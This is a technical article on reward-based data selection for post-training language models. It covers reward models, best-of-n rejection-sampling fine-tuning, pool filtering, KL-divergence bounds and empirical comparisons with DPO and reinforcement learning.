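# Reward-based data selection for post-training language models: whether filtering by reward score gives better fine-tuned models

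## Reward models and the three ways they select training data

Reward-based data selection is a family of methods for choosing a language model's training examples. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to predict how good people would find the answer. Developers keep the examples with high numbers and drop the others. They use these methods in post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. In pretraining, which comes first, a model learns only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how models from the two stages continue "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B gave the right name and then ran on into calendar entries and scraps of web text, while a post-trained model of the same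 size answered in two sentences.

Whether such selection works depends on whether the score picks better examples and whether training on those examples produces a better model. Selection can pick better examples without improving the model, since an excellent answer may teach a model nothing that it could not already do, and each discarded answer leaves the training data less varied. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) defines the objective that a selection method should maximise as a property of the model trained on the selected data.

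### Training on answers and training on preferences

The plainest form of post-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the answer. Training lowers the loss by raising that probability. Developers usually leave the prompt's own tokens out of the sum, as Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, explains, so the model learns from the answers alone. Nothing in the formula depends on whether $y$ is any good. A poor answer pulls on the model just as a good one does, and that is the whole case for filtering.

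Other methods learn from comparisons. A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt, one marked chosen ($y_c$) and the other rejected ($y_r$), by a person or by another model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on such pairs with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_c) - \beta \log \rho(y_r)\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

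Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. The ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how much an answer's probability has changed since training began. At the start both ratios equal 1 and the loss is 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer while halving that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.626. The loss depends only on the relative size of the two ratios, so it can also fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely, if the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

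### Where the score comes from

Developers train most reward models on the same kind of pairs. The standard recipe takes a language model, adds a small output layer that produces one number $r(x, y)$, and assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a judge prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

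Equal scores mean even odds; a lead of one point means a 73 percent chance of winning, and a lead of three points 95 percent. Training then maximises the probability of the choices that people actually made, which amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The DPO loss has the same form as this one, with $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of $r$. Both losses depend only on differences in score between answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the loss. This makes comparisons of scores across prompts unreliable.

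Annotators sometimes rate each answer, say from 1 to 5, instead of comparing two. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to convert the ratings into pairs and discard the size of the gap between them. Meta's Llama 2 team used the gap by subtracting a margin inside the $\sigma$ above. If one answer was rated 5 and another 2, the loss treated them as tied when the reward model scored the first three points higher. The team removed the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns. A developer can also fit the ratings directly with ordinary regression.

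Scores can also come from an LLM judge or a verifier. An LLM judge is a general language model that a developer prompts to rate or compare answers, typically with a list of criteria and a fixed format for the verdict. It needs no separate training, but Lambert reports that judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on tests of how well scorers rank answers. A verifier checks correctness against a known answer, a software test or a rule. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs*, similarly distinguish between the scalar signals of reward models, the binary signals common in mathematics, and written feedback.

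Some papers use "verifier" loosely for a model that has learned to predict whether an answer is correct. Such a model, often called an outcome reward model, trains on right and wrong labels and needs no preference pairs, but its output is still an estimate and can be wrong. For data selection, the important distinction is between learned scores and actual checks. A learned score may favour length or a certain style, whereas a test that compares final answers does not, though it will pass a correct answer reached by bad reasoning.

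### Three operations on one table of scores

Albalak and colleagues split any selection method into a utility function, which assigns each example a number, and a selection mechanism, which uses the numbers to decide which examples to keep. With a reward model, the utility is the reward score. The selection mechanisms differ considerably, but a small table that Lambert uses to illustrate two of them can illustrate all three. It lists the scores of four answers to each of five prompts, and the last three columns show the result of each mechanism.

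| Prompt | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Best for this prompt | In the top five overall | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | none | 0.3 |

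**Best-of-n selection** keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers to each prompt. Here $n$ is 4, and five answers are kept, one per prompt. Supervised fine-tuning on the kept answers is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Developers commonly draw 10 to 30 answers or more per prompt, sampling with enough randomness that the answers differ. The reward model compares only answers to the same prompt, as it was trained to do.

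**Pool filtering** ranks all the answers together by score and keeps the top fraction. The top five of the twenty include two answers to prompt 3 and none to prompt 5, although the training set is the same size as before. Lambert warns that this can tilt the data towards easy prompts. The effect is stronger when the pool holds only one answer per prompt, as it usually does. If only the first column existed and a developer kept the top two answers, prompts 3 and 1 would remain. Prompts 2 and 4 would be dropped because their one recorded answer was weak, even though the same model could write answers to both that score 0.8.

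**Choosing pairs or prompts** means using the scores to decide which ones to train on. For DPO, a developer might pair the best answer to each prompt with the worst and keep the pairs whose reward margin, the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's, is at least 0.5. That keeps prompts 1, 3 and 4. Keeping only the pairs with the largest margins can hurt results, though a larger margin may give a clearer training signal. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports that results on two instruction-following benchmarks fell sharply when only the tenth of pairs with the largest score differences remained.

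Prompt selection keeps or drops a prompt based on how its answers score as a group. *EmbodiedMind* (2026), a paper on models for robots, samples several answers to each prompt and applies a threshold for correctness. It labels the prompt easy if all the answers pass, hard if none do, and uncertain if only some do. The training set keeps the uncertain prompts and a controlled share of the easy ones. With a threshold of 0.65, prompt 5 in the table would be labeled hard and dropped, and the other four would be kept. Unlike in pool filtering, high scores on every answer would count against a prompt.

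### What becomes of the score afterwards

Reinforcement learning can use the very same reward model. There the model in training writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the scores shape each update. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) sets the two objectives side by side. Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward of the model's own answers,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x, y),$$

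whereas the SFT loss contains no $r$. The score decides what enters the training set and then drops out. An appendix to *DeepSeekMath* (2024) makes the same point through the weight that each method puts on an example: in supervised fine-tuning it is always 1.

In the table, best-of-n selection keeps one answer at 0.9 and another at 0.6, and both then influence the model equally. The answers at 0.2 have no influence, so the model isn't trained to avoid them. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats this as reward-weighted training with the negative examples removed. It notes that the objective then has an upper bound, which keeps training stable, whereas training on negative examples can ruin a model. However, the model can at most learn to imitate the filtered set until someone samples and scores new answers. DPO on selected pairs does train the model away from the rejected answer, which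 stays in the loss, but it discards the margin used to select the pair, so a pair with a margin of 0.6 starts with the same weight as one with 0.5.

Errors in the reward score also affect selection differently from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning keeps generating new answers for the reward model to score and can reinforce an error over thousands of updates, while a filter can only pick from answers that already exist.

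In practice developers use both. WebGPT in 2021 and Anthropic's early assistant in 2022 used rejection sampling, while OpenAI's InstructGPT made SFT, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning the standard recipe. *Llama 2* (2023) used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning for its first rounds of preference training, then ran PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, on the result. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, identifies the next major change as DeepSeek R1 in 2025, which made reinforcement learning the main part of post-training but kept a round of SFT on rejection-sampled answers before the last stage. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) follows that pattern, with a round of fine-tuning between its two stages of reinforcement learning. An answer is included in that round only if it passes the same verifiable reward used in the reinforcement learning,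 along with two other filters.

### What a filtered model has to beat

The score does not appear in the training loss, so the only way to learn whether it helped is to train other models without it and compare. The result can depend on which model is used for comparison. *ToolRM* (2025) ranked 16,000 training examples with a reward model for tool calling, in which answers consist of calls to outside software, and kept the top 8,000. The model trained on those reached 62.5 percent average accuracy. That was 8.5 points above the starting model (54.0 percent), 1.5 points above a model trained on all 16,000 examples (61.0 percent), and 4.1 points above one trained on a random 8,000 (58.4 percent).

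Most of the first figure is the gain that any fine-tuning would give. A developer can use the comparison with the full dataset, 1.5 points, to decide whether to filter or keep everything. The comparison with the equal-size random baseline, 4.1 points, isolates the effect of selecting by score. *OnceSelect* (2026) says a random subset shows whether a method "provides benefits beyond reducing the number of training examples".

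*Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) found that random subsets of 5 to 15 percent frequently did worse than the full dataset, especially the smallest ones. But sometimes a random subset does nearly as well as the full data, and then a filtered subset that matches the full data may owe little to the score. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026), which trained models to reason in Greek, gives an example. It scored each written-out chain of reasoning for its structure, with most weight on signs of backtracking, and kept the top 15,607 of 62,562. This is pool filtering, although the score came from a hand-built formula rather than a reward model. The model trained on the selected quarter scored 69.5, the same as the model trained on all the data, but only 0.5 points above the 69.0 from a random quarter.

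The examples selected by the formula had a mean structure score of 0.836, compared with 0.587 for the random ones. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had predicted that this difference would raise the trained model's score by more than 2 points, but the gain was half a point.

Even that half-point difference is not meaningful. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran the same training three times, changing only the random seed, they got 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They estimated that detecting a difference of 3.2 points would take about 40 seeds for each method. Three runs of one model give a poor estimate of the noise, and that estimate may not apply to other models. Still, a 1.5-point lead over the full dataset, like the one in ToolRM, needs repeated runs before it is strong evidence.

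A fair random baseline also has to match the selection operation. Lambert compares best-of-n selection with choosing a random answer to each prompt, which keeps the prompts fixed and varies only the answer, and compares selecting the top answers overall with a random draw from the whole table. If the model trained on selected answers does not beat the one trained on random answers, either the reward model or the sampled answers carry no useful signal for that task. *DeGMatch* (2026) uses the same starting model and training recipe in every comparison, and adds a baseline that selects the longest examples. Longer examples give a model more text to learn from, so a score that favours them could win for that reason alone.

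A model fine-tuned on answers that one reward model scores highly will tend to produce more answers of that kind, whether they are better or merely share some feature that raises the score. Its score from that reward model is therefore almost certain to rise, and the rise is weak evidence of quality. The fine-tuned model needs to be evaluated by people, a verifier, or at least a scorer with different origins. A second reward model may be less independent than it looks, since *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models give slightly higher scores to answers written by the language model they were built on. Raw scores from two reward models also can't be compared directly, because each model has its own range. *RewardBench 2* converts them to ranks within each prompt before averaging.

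## Keeping the best of several answers to one prompt

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning starts with a reward model and a model that already follows instructions. A developer chooses the prompts, often reusing those from supervised fine-tuning, although Lambert warns that reuse can cause some overfitting. The model writes $n$ answers to each prompt, usually at a sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) between 0.7 and 1.0. The reward model scores the answers, and the developer fine-tunes on the best one for each prompt. The new model can then write answers for another round.

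Developers vary these steps, and Lambert notes that nobody has published clear settings for the fine-tuning. Some collect answers from several models instead of only the one in training. When developers use a verifier instead of a reward model, many answers tie for first place, so they need a rule for ties. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), a paper on ordering recommended items, samples eight answers and keeps the first that passes. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains models for weather reporting, keeps up to two passing runs per question, choosing those with fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter text. The tie rule is a second selection criterion, so it shifts the Zephyrus-R1 data towards shorter runs even though the verifier doesn't reward brevity.

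The term "rejection sampling" comes from statistics, where it means drawing samples from a convenient distribution and discarding some so that the rest follow a different one. The same mathematics shows how far the kept answers move from what the model would ordinarily write.

### The distribution of the best answer

For one prompt, let $F(s)$ be the probability that a single answer scores $s$ or less. The best of $n$ answers scores $s$ or less only if all $n$ do, which has probability $F(s)^n$. With four answers, the best one therefore has a 1 in 16 chance of scoring in the bottom half of the model's answers to that prompt.

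Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the probability of keeping a particular answer $y$. If no two different answers have the same score, it is

$$\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n,$$

where $F(y)$ is the chance that a fresh answer scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. Suppose the model gives an answer 10 percent of the time, and that answer beats 80 percent of what the model writes. Then $F$ is 0.9 and $F^-$ is 0.8, and best-of-4 selection keeps it with probability 0.656 − 0.410, or about 25 percent. An equally common answer with the lowest score survives once in 10,000 draws.

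Long answers in free text usually have minute probabilities, so $F$ and $F^-$ almost coincide. Call their common value $u$, the answer's percentile. Selection then multiplies the answer's original probability by about $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence from the original model is the average logarithm of that factor over the kept answers:

$$\text{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log u \, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

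because the integral equals $-1/n$. The formula is exact if scores vary continuously and no single answer has a positive probability of its own.

A language model has a finite number of possible answers, so the formula gives only an upper bound on the KL divergence. Several earlier papers had treated it as exact, but Beirami and colleagues gave a counterexample. If a model has two equally likely outputs and the reward model scores one higher, unlimited sampling can at most make that output certain, at a KL divergence of $\log 2$, or 0.69. The formula gives 1.84 at $n = 16$. They also show that the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the model's most likely answer. With $n = 16$ and $\delta$ at one in a million, the error is below 0.0005 nats. The formula is therefore reliable for essays, where any single answer is very unlikely, but not for one-word replies.

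Selection with a verifier has a similar limit. If a share $p$ of the model's answers is correct and the developer breaks ties at random, selection can at most multiply the probability of each correct answer by $1/p$, so the KL divergence never exceeds $\log(1/p)$. This limit is 1.39 nats for a prompt the model solves 25% of the time, but only 0.11 nats for one it solves 90% of the time, so even with many more samples, the answers kept for the easier prompt would differ little from the model's unselected answers.

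### Why extra samples bring less

The gain in score depends on how the scores are distributed. If the distribution is normal, the best of $n$ answers compares with an average answer as follows.

| Answers per prompt | Rise in mean score, in standard deviations | KL divergence, in nats | Chance that the kept answer outscores a fresh one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
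| 64 | 2.34 | 3.17 | 98.5% |

The last column is $n/(n+1)$, which Beirami and colleagues prove is an upper limit. Like the KL column, it depends only on how answers rank, so it holds for any distribution of scores, unlike the rise in mean score.

Going from 1 answer to 4 raises the mean score of the best answer by 1.03 standard deviations. Going from 4 to 16 adds 0.74, and going from 16 to 64 adds only 0.58. The gains shrink partly because a new answer has a $1/(n+1)$ chance of beating all $n$ before it and otherwise changes nothing. When it does beat them, the margin is usually small, because very high scores are increasingly rare in a normal distribution. For large $n$, the gain grows roughly with the square root of $\log n$, so doubling the gain means raising $n$ to the fourth power. The KL divergence, however, keeps growing by nearly 1.4 nats with every fourfold increase in $n$.

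Variety also falls quickly. At $n = 4$, an answer of median quality is half as likely among the kept answers as in the original model, and at $n = 64$ such an answer is almost never kept. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a different proof of the KL bound and also bounds the divergence in the opposite direction, which measures how improbable selection makes the original model's typical answers. This second bound, $n - 1 - \log n$, rises from 1.6 nats at $n = 4$ to 58.8 at $n = 64$, much faster than the divergence in the table.

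These gains are all in score, and *WebGPT* (2021) shows that the gain in human preference can be much smaller. WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions with a web browser, used best-of-64 selection when it answered but did not train on the selected answers. According to the table, a kept answer can outscore a fresh one up to 98.5 percent of the time, but people preferred the best-of-64 answers only 68 percent of the time. Noise in human judgment explains some of the difference, but a score that perfectly tracked what those people wanted would presumably have produced a higher figure. With an imperfect reward model, true quality can even fall as $n$ grows.

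Repeating the cycle gives strong selection with fewer answers per prompt than one round with a very large $n$. If fine-tuning perfectly reproduced the distribution of the kept answers, the new model's scores would follow $F^n$, and the best score among $n$ new answers would follow $F^{n^2}$. Three rounds of best-of-4 selection would then match one round of best-of-64, using 12 answers per prompt instead of 64. Real training falls short of this because one kept answer per prompt is a small sample of the distribution, and mistakes carry over from each round to the next. The KL formula is limited in the same way, since it describes the training set, which the trained model only approximates.

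### An exact rule and its practical substitutes

Reinforcement learning from a reward model usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. The objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\, r(x,y) - \alpha\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, so high-scoring answers become more likely and none disappears entirely.

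A developer can draw from that solution without any training. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, restate the known rule: sample an answer from the original model and accept it with probability

$$\exp\left(\frac{r - r_{\max}}{\alpha}\right),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is a number that no score exceeds. An answer enters the accepted set with its original probability times the chance of acceptance, and that chance is $e^{r/\alpha}$ times a constant. The accepted answers therefore follow the optimum exactly.

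The rule rejects most samples. The four answers to the first prompt in the earlier table scored 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. With $r_{\max}$ at 1 and $\alpha$ at 0.1, the answer that scored 0.7 has a 5 percent chance of being accepted, and the others have less than 1 percent each. A developer would have to draw about 70 answers like these to keep one. The developer would also need to know $r_{\max}$, and a learned reward model's output usually has no fixed upper limit.

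Best-of-n selection avoids both problems, since it always keeps one answer and doesn't require a maximum reward. It is covered by Anil and colleagues' framework, GRAFT, which applies to any selection rule under which a higher score or a higher rank in the batch never lowers an answer's chance of acceptance. They prove that the distribution of accepted answers solves the penalised problem above, with the reward replaced by $\alpha$ times the logarithm of the answer's average chance of acceptance. For best-of-n selection, this new reward is $\alpha(n-1)\log F(r)$.

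The reshaped reward depends only on the answer's percentile, not on how far its score exceeds the others. If a reward model gives one odd answer a score of 50 and all the others scores between 0 and 1, that answer would dominate under the exact rule, but under best-of-n selection it only ranks first. The drawback is that a large, real difference in quality counts no more than a trivial one. Keeping the top $K$ of $n$ answers instead of only the best weakens the preference for high scores, which disappears at $K = n$.

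For normally distributed scores, best-of-n selection achieves 91 to 93 percent of the largest possible gain in mean score at the three KL divergences from the original model listed in the table. Multiplying a normal distribution by $e^{r/\alpha}$ raises its mean without changing its spread, and the largest possible rise, in standard deviations, is the square root of twice the KL divergence. This gives 1.13, 1.92 and 2.52 at the three divergences, compared with 1.03, 1.77 and 2.34 for best-of-n.

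Anil and colleagues experimented on diffusion models, which generate images or molecules by removing noise step by step. The proof applies to any generator, but the experimental gains may not carry over to text. One of their rules might still be useful for text. To stop a molecule generator from repeating itself, they kept only one copy of each valid molecule, which raises the reshaped reward of rare structures. A developer could likewise keep only one copy of each distinct solution to a mathematics problem.

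### From STaR to Llama 3

Repeatedly training a model on its own filtered answers predates most chat assistants. STaR, published in 2022, trained a model on its own worked solutions when they reached the right answer. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) says that STaR generated one solution per problem, always choosing the most likely next token, and supplied the correct answer as a hint on hard problems. Each round restarted from the original pretrained model. In 2023, RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) gave the procedure its now usual form, with several answers per prompt and each round continuing from the current model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* groups ReST and ReST-EM, also from 2023, with STaR because they too train on filtered answers from the model itself or one close to it.

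Meta used rejection sampling for Llama 3, as it had for Llama 2. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open post-training recipe, cites Llama 3 as an example of the method's growing popularity for frontier models. The Tülu 3 team also tried rejection sampling but left it out of the final recipe because the gains were "minimal for the amount of compute required".

That verdict is about cost, and the report gives no figures for it. The team had similar trouble with an online version of DPO, which also trains on fresh answers from the current model. On mathematics problems, it improved results little or not at all on one benchmark and worsened them on another. By then, their model may have had little left to gain from training on its own answers, whichever method they used.

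### Comparisons with reinforcement learning and DPO

Xiong and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of RAFT with the reinforcement learning method GRPO. They trained two models on mathematics problems, and a verifier checked each final answer against the known one. Both methods used 1,024 prompts per round and drew four answers per prompt. GRPO scores each answer relative to the average for its prompt, so it trains the model towards better answers and away from worse ones. The table shows average accuracy on three benchmarks, with each method's settings tuned separately.

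| Method | Answers used in training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | correct only | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | correct only, reweighted | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | pairs | 48.8 | not reported |
| PPO | correct and incorrect | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| Reinforce | correct and incorrect | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | correct and incorrect | 56.3 | 28.4 |

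Plain RAFT nearly matches PPO on the Qwen model and beats iterative DPO by 3.5 points. RAFT++ comes within 0.2 points of GRPO on the Qwen model and within 0.8 on the Llama model, but these gaps are too small to settle which method is better. None of the runs trained on randomly chosen answers, so the table compares ways of using the verifier's judgments but doesn't show how much the judgments themselves contributed. The setting also favours RAFT because a verifier makes few mistakes about final answers, while a learned reward model may make many. The training loop also resamples every 1,024 prompts, whereas chat models are typically trained in a few large rounds.

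Fine-tuning on selected answers comes so close to reinforcement learning partly because the two objectives are related. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, describe SFT on filtered data as maximising a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective when rewards are sparse. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a short derivation gives such a bound. For any positive $z$, $z \geq 1 + \log z$, and so

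$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\, r\right] \geq \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[r\left(1 + \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)\right].$$

The left side is the expected reward of the model being trained. Training can change only one part of the lower bound on the right, the average log-probability of the correct answers, which is the SFT objective on the kept data. The two sides are equal at the start of training and diverge as the model changes. If training triples the probability of a correct answer, that answer's contribution to the expected reward also triples, but its contribution to the bound grows by a factor of only 2.10.

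Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by giving each example an importance weight. They report that the weighted version can outperform SFT on the same curated data and is competitive with more advanced reinforcement learning algorithms, scoring 66.7 percent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. RAFT++ makes a similar correction, weighting each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model sampled the answer, and capping that ratio. Xiong and colleagues found that the correction added 3.8 points on Qwen and 1.7 on Llama. Without the cap, the weighted version did worse than plain RAFT, so the theoretical argument for weighting doesn't guarantee better results in practice.

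Comparisons with DPO give mixed results. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) tested the two methods on hard questions and found that DPO beat SFT on correct answers by 4.8 percent when the model had one attempt per question, but did 11 percent worse when a question counted as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. The SFT objective may explain part of this. The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so SFT heavily penalises the model for giving any of the kept solutions a very low probability. The DPO loss compares only relative changes, so it has no such penalty.

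Rejection-sampling fine-tuning and DPO can be combined, and many recipes run them in that order. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) measured what the fine-tuning step adds by skipping it. An 8-billion-parameter model that started at 31.0 percent reached 42.8 with both steps and 37.1 with DPO alone, a difference of 5.7 points (95 percent confidence interval 4.6 to 6.9). Skipping fine-tuning reduced the number of preference pairs by only 7 percent, so a shortage of pairs does not explain the result. A 27-billion-parameter model that started at 79.0 percent reached 79.6 with both steps and 78.8 with DPO alone, a difference of 0.8 points (p = 0.026 before any correction for multiple tests).

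The stronger model had much less room for improvement and probably less to learn from its own answers. But starting strength isn't the whole explanation. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* applied the step to a model of only 1.7 billion parameters, using 6,000 prompts and keeping at most one answer for each. Every kept answer put the right item first, so selection had improved the training set by the verifier's standard, but none of the resulting models beat the starting model on the development data.

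*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect reinforcement learning to beat direct training on a fixed set of preferences. On many tasks, judging an answer is easier than producing one, so a reward model can learn to judge from relatively little data. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among models that score well under that simple reward model. The argument is about reinforcement learning, but rejection-sampling fine-tuning might share some of this advantage because it also uses a separate scorer to judge fresh answers.

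### What discarding the other answers costs

With $n = 16$, a developer generates and scores 16 answers but trains on only one. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out that the model must then learn the boundary between good and bad answers from good ones alone, which may take many examples or further rounds. The paper argues that extra rounds increase the risk of collapse, in which a model's output becomes narrow and repetitive.

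Experiments by Xiong and colleagues support part of that concern. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed after about 100 rounds and GRPO overtook it. Over the same period, the entropy of its output, a measure of how widely the model spreads its choices, fell much faster than under GRPO. A model with low entropy writes nearly the same solution every time, so sampling again finds nothing new to select. Training on incorrect answers seems to slow this narrowing. Raising the upper cap on the RAFT++ weights also helped, stabilising the Llama model's entropy and improving its later results.

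Incorrect answers can also do harm. When Xiong and colleagues removed different parts of the training data from Reinforce, the simplest reinforcement learning method, the largest improvement came from dropping prompts whose sampled answers were all wrong. Such prompts provide no reward signal in GRPO, because every answer's reward equals the group average, and Xiong and colleagues attribute most of GRPO's advantage over Reinforce to this. Their own variant, which drops prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong, scored 56.4 on Qwen and 28.5 on Llama, about level with GRPO. Much of the benefit credited to reinforcement learning in these experiments therefore comes from choosing which prompts to train on.

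Discarding incorrect answers also gives easy prompts more weight in the training set, even though every prompt gets the same number of samples. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) identifies this bias in methods that keep all correct answers. With four samples per prompt, a prompt the model solves 90 percent of the time contributes 3.6 answers on average, and one it solves 10 percent of the time contributes 0.4. Keeping at most one correct answer per prompt reduces the ratio from nine to one to about three to one, but the hard prompt still contributes nothing about two-thirds of the time.

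Solutions with correct final answers can also contain flawed reasoning. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) used Claude to judge the correct solutions in a sample of 2,000 from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and 26.28 percent of them had flawed reasoning. Rejection sampling with a verifier would keep all of these flawed solutions for training. They then scored each step with a process reward model, which rates intermediate reasoning, and dropped the half of the correct solutions with the weakest support. This removed 65.88 percent of the flawed solutions, while dropping half at random would be expected to remove 50 percent.

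Accepting or rejecting whole runs is especially wasteful for long tasks, because a failed run may contain dozens of useful steps. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) trained models to fix software bugs from recorded attempts. Excluding the failed attempts improved the share of resolved bugs by 2.4 percent. Keeping them, but leaving out of the loss the steps that an LLM judge marked as incorrect, improved it by 3.7 percent. The incorrect steps stayed in the context, so the model could learn to recover from mistakes without learning to make them.

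*WEFT* (2026), which prepares models to use software tools, avoids the waste earlier in the process. It divides each run into small tasks with a verifier for each. When a task fails, the system restores the state from before the failure and resamples only that task, up to a fixed number of retries. The finished training example contains only steps that passed. However, the model never trains on mistakes and their corrections, which Slinko and colleagues deliberately keep.

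Rejection sampling is still commonly used before reinforcement learning in 2026, often with the same criteria in both stages. *RubricHub* (2026) collects answers from several models and scores each against a weighted list of criteria written for that prompt. It discards answers below a threshold, fine-tunes on the best one left, and then uses the same criteria as the reward for reinforcement learning. *Zephyrus-R1* tests fine-tuning on selected runs both alone and before reinforcement learning. Its 4-billion-parameter model earned full credit with the required tool on 31.7 percent of its runs, and its 27-billion-parameter model on 55.0 percent, so under the same rules the weaker model had fewer successful runs of its own to learn from.

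## Filtering a pool of answers across many prompts

Best-of-n selection needs a reward model only to rank answers to the same prompt. Pool filtering also compares scores across prompts, so it may keep a proof over a recipe because the proof scored higher. The usual way of training a reward model doesn't determine how scores for different prompts compare.

### Scores without a common zero

Take a reward model $r$ and add to each score a number $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt but not on the answer:

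$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x).$$

The added number cancels out of the difference in reward between any two answers to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry loss contains only such differences. The models $r$ and $r'$ therefore fit the training pairs equally well, rank the answers to every prompt identically and make the same best-of-n choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, concludes that a reward model's zero level is arbitrary for each prompt. Common benchmarks don't reveal the added number either. *RewardBench 2* mostly counts how often a reward model scores the correct answer highest among four answers to one prompt, so $r$ and $r'$ would get the same result.

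A pool filter can still treat the two models very differently. Suppose a developer has three answers to each of two prompts and keeps two of the six.

| | Scores for prompt A | Scores for prompt B | Answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 1.0, 0.5, −1.0 | 0.8, 0.2, −0.9 | A's first, B's first |
| Every B score raised by 2 | 1.0, 0.5, −1.0 | 2.8, 2.2, 1.1 | B's first, B's second |

In both rows, the Bradley-Terry formula gives B's first answer a 65 percent chance of beating B's second. But after the shift, B's worst answer outscores A's best, and prompt A drops out of the training set. A fixed cutoff has the same weakness. With a cutoff of 0.7, two answers pass before the shift and four pass after it.

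Real reward models don't have random offsets, though. A single network scores every prompt, so if it learns from some comparisons to give factual errors lower scores, it will probably do the same on other prompts. The loss allows meaningful offsets but doesn't require them. A filter also needs some offset, because some prompts have only good answers and others only poor ones. If the aim is a set of good answers, more of them should come from the first kind of prompt.

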